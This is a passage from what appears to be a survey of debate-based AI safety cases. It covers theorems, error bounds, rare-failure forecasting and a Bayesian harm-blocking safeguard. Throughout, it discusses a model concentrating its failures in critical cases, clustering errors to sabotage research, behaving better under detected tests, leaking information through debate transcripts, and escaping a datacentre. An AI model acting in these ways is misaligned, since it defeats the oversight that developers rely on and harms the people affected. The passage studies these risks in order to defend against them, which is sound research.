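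However, the estimator can also defeat some correct arguments by slightly lowering its probability for every subclaim. The theorem therefore requires stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most e, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρe. If a conclusion needs all ten of its subclaims, ρ is 10. If it needs only a majority of many subclaims, and two thirds of the subclaims support it, ρ is about 4.

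Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that at an approximate equilibrium, in which the prover commits to a strategy and the estimator responds, the prover correctly answers a question drawn from a fixed distribution with probability above 1−5ε. The theorem assumes that some available prover can answer every subclaim in its own argument and that the argument is ρ-stable. Each assumption may fail on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, where d is the depth of the debate, and the equilibrium must hold to within the same margin.

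With ρ = 4, d = 5 and ε = 0.01, the theorem guarantees that 95% of answers are correct if each assumption fails on no more than about one question in 400,000. For an error rate of one in a million, each assumption may fail on no more than one question in 20 billion, a rate that no realistic test could confirm.

The estimator may also need a great deal of computation. With ten subclaims per round and the same ρ, d and ε, the theorem's upper bound is about 5 × 10²² steps for each bit of the question's length, ignoring constants. The true requirement may be far smaller. But the proof constructs the estimator by gradient descent on the true answers, which nobody has, so it shows only that a good estimator exists. Evidence is again needed to show whether ordinary training finds one.

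If an argument is unstable, debate becomes less useful but not less safe. A good estimator still wins on average against false arguments, but the debate may also reject true ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that the main theorem in an earlier preprint had an error because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version corrects the error, but a safety case based on the earlier version would have relied on a faulty proof.

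### How many debates expose a false claim

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) replaces the estimator's probabilities with random checks. Suppose a conclusion holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and the prover claims that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at least 17 of those 66 papers don't support it. An opponent that knows nothing about the papers can pick one of the 66 at random and have about a one in four chance of finding a false claim. If the prover claims only 50 supporting papers, a single false claim would overturn the majority, and a random pick might find it only one time in 50. The new rules let the opponent win at once by showing that an argument is this sensitive.

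If the chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ at every level, a debate with d levels exposes a false answer with probability at least ρ^(−d), which is 1 in 1,024 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. An honest prover with a sufficiently stable argument never loses, so a single loss is enough to reject an answer. At these values, 3,067 debates expose a false answer with probability at least 95%. Checking every branch would take 9.5 billion judgments if each claim had 99 subclaims.

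Li and colleagues also prove that their method is close to the best possible when a checker can only ask for human judgments and cannot use any structure in them. With ρ = 4 at each of five levels, any such checker that is right 95% of the time needs at least 922 judgments. Their theorem covers each individual question, while the prover-estimator theorem covers the average question. In their method, following the rules honestly is the best strategy whatever the other side does.

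A developer can therefore calculate in advance how many debates are enough to check one answer, as with a PAC guarantee. The theorem doesn't show how much training the debaters need before they play this well.

### Learning from verdicts

Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study the training problem itself in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions and see only the judge's verdict, not the true answer, after each debate.

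One of their examples shows how a run can look as if it has converged when it hasn't. A question has two possible answers, and the proposing debater has two possible arguments, only one of which is conclusive. If the proposer uses the inconclusive argument, the verdict depends entirely on the responding debater's reply. Suppose the proposer picks an answer and an argument at random and keeps them for as long as it wins, while the responder always concedes. With probability one quarter, the proposer starts with the wrong answer and the inconclusive argument, and it then wins every debate with that wrong answer.

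The proposer's reward in this case stays at its maximum, so a developer who looked only at the reward would conclude that training had succeeded. The debaters aren't at an equilibrium, because the responder could win by objecting. But the responder's behaviour counts as optimal if its objective is to minimise its worst-case losses, since a proposer with a conclusive argument would beat any reply. Lechner and colleagues suggest counting only the losses the responder could have avoided. With that objective, the expected number of wrong answers in the example falls to at most 1.5, however long training lasts.

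A single wrong verdict can also cause several mistakes. For every d, Lechner and colleagues construct a problem that a learner can solve with d mistakes if all verdicts are right, but in which k wrong verdicts cause on the order of d·k mistakes, even if the debaters cooperate. Suppose d is 10 and the judge is wrong in 1% of a million debates. Leaving out constants, the debaters may then give 100,000 wrong answers, an error rate of 10%. An ordinary online learner that sees the true labels, except for 10,000 wrong ones, would make little more than 10,000 mistakes.

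The effect of a debate also depends on who judges it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) compares judges' beliefs before and after a debate, to separate the effect of the debate from what they already knew. The human judges improved and the weaker AI judges did not. Judges who were less confident beforehand gained more. These results are encouraging for debate with human judges, but the safety case sketch uses an AI model to simulate them, because people couldn't judge enough debates. The safety case would therefore need separate evidence that this model is accurate.

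### One failure in a million

Suppose all four claims hold and the error rate is one in a million. The expected number of failures in a billion interactions is then 1,000. Suppose also that 10,000 of those interactions are critical, meaning that a failure would do serious harm. If failures occur at random, the expected number of critical failures is 0.01. But a capable model that chose when to fail could place all 1,000 failures among the critical interactions, failing in a tenth of them with the same overall error rate.

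Buhl and colleagues try to limit the damage by continuing to train during deployment. Every answer and action becomes the subject of a debate, and the developers retrain the model after every k decisions, so it can't exploit a new kind of situation for long. Let m be the most harm that a single decision can do. Compared with an ideal system, the total harm over T decisions is then on the order of

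m·k·√T + m·ε′·T.

The first term comes from changes in the situations the model meets. For k = 100, it is 0.1m per decision after a million decisions and 0.01m after 100 million. The second term comes from the errors that remain at equilibrium, and it stays at ε′m per decision however long the system runs.

A developer can accept this bound and wait for the average to fall if a bad decision wastes an hour of a researcher's time. But the bound is useless if a single decision can cause a catastrophe, because m is then enormous and retraining comes after the harm. Buhl and colleagues therefore restrict their argument to low-stakes settings, in which m·k is small compared with everything at stake.

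For the fourth claim, they propose to estimate how many bad actions the agent would need for successful sabotage, and to show that it can't take that many in one run. Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 0.001 and sabotage takes ten bad actions. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in one run is about one in nine million. But an agent that makes ten errors in every tenth run and none in the others has the same average error rate. Resetting the datacentre helps stop errors from building up across runs but doesn't prevent them from clustering in one. The argument therefore needs a limit on the number of errors in each run, not just on the average error rate.

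In the sketch, the developers also train a version of the model to debate whether the final paper contains false claims, and they use the paper only if it passes several debates in a row. This would make crude sabotage harder, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a paper might still mislead its readers with only true statements. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) raises a related concern, that a debater can be honest, stay within its task and still disclose information it shouldn't through the transcript.

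### Forecasting rare failures

Developers can also look for rare failures directly, but a test may contain only 1,000 queries while a deployed model answers billions. By the 3/n rule, 1,000 queries without a failure still allow about 300 failures in the next 100,000.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by estimating the probability that it produces a harmful response, even if the response they saw was harmless. They then extrapolate from the riskiest queries in the test, assuming that the negative logarithm of the highest risk follows a power law in the number of queries. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a probability of 10⁻⁸ of producing harmful instructions, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold, so the forecast is 10⁻²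 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the riskiest in 100,000. A test with 1,000 queries would probably show no failure, even though the riskiest query in a deployment of 100,000 would produce harmful instructions one time in ten.

They tested this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances, using several Claude models from 2024. With 900 test queries and 90,000 simulated deployment queries, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the sample sizes they tried for the riskiest query, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average, measured on a logarithmic scale. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries.

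The forecasts are useful as warnings, but they aren't guarantees. They depend on the ten riskiest queries in the test and assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Real attackers would adapt to the model's answers, but the simulated attackers in the misuse experiments didn't.

A model that recognises tests could break this assumption even if the queries looked alike. If it behaved better whenever it detected signs of a test, the measured risks would be too low, and so would the forecasts based on them. Debate during deployment has an advantage here because the developers train on the model's real work.

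### Criticism from safety engineering

Engineers have written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways for decades. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, argue that AI researchers have borrowed the name and left out much of the method. In their view, a safety case should follow a system from first design to retirement. Engineers list the hazards, remove those they can, reduce the rest and record who accepts the remaining risk. Aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and not crashing in tests is only one part of the argument. Feakins and colleagues warn that a case written at the end can become "paper safety", a document that merely confirms a decision already made.

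They include the debate sketch in the literature they criticise, although some of their criticism applies less to it than to other work. The sketch is mostly about how developers should train the system, and it also covers deployment. It covers hazards in much less detail. It names three threats (research sabotage, malicious code and the agent's escape from the datacentre) but works through only the first. It also leaves the evidence for some claims blank. Buhl and colleagues present the sketch as a way to find research problems, and the gaps are useful for that, but a developer would have to fill them before deploying a system.

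Feakins and colleagues also doubt that many of safety engineering's quantitative methods will work for systems as complex and unpredictable as large language models. Their example safety argument, about deception and weapons of mass destruction, is qualitative. It would make a developer's reasoning easier to inspect, but it wouldn't provide the missing value of ε.

### Bounding harm with Bayesian hypotheses

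Bengio and co-authors proposed another safeguard with a limit argument in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Before the agent acts, a separate program estimates the probability of harm and blocks the action if the estimate is too high. The program has a list of hypotheses about the world, and because the true one is unknown, it selects one that is both plausible and cautious. To do this, it multiplies each hypothesis's posterior probability (its probability given the data so far) by the chance of harm under that hypothesis. It then takes the hypothesis with the largest product and uses the chance of harm under it as the estimate.

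If the data are independent draws from a fixed source and the true hypothesis is on the list, its posterior probability eventually exceeds that of every rival that makes different predictions. From then on, the chosen hypothesis has at least as large a product as the true one and no larger a posterior probability, so it must predict at least as much harm, and the program never underestimates the danger. Nobody can compute in advance when that point comes.

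A second bound applies from the start and doesn't require independent data. If the true hypothesis has prior probability w, with probability at least 1−δ its posterior probability never falls below δw. The program can consider every hypothesis at or above that threshold and assume the worst prediction among them. For w = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the threshold is 0.0005, and at most 2,000 hypotheses can meet it at any time. For w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰ and the same δ, the threshold is about 4 × 10⁻³², and so many hypotheses might meet it that the program would block almost everything. The same problem affects Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent when the true environment has a tiny prior probability.

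This safeguard is better suited than debate to preventing single catastrophes, because it bounds the risk of each action separately and acts before the harm occurs. But it needs a list of hypotheses that includes the truth and can predict the harm, and no computer can come close to computing exact posterior probabilities over a list that rich. An approximation could miss the one hypothesis that predicts the disaster, and the theorems don't cover that error.
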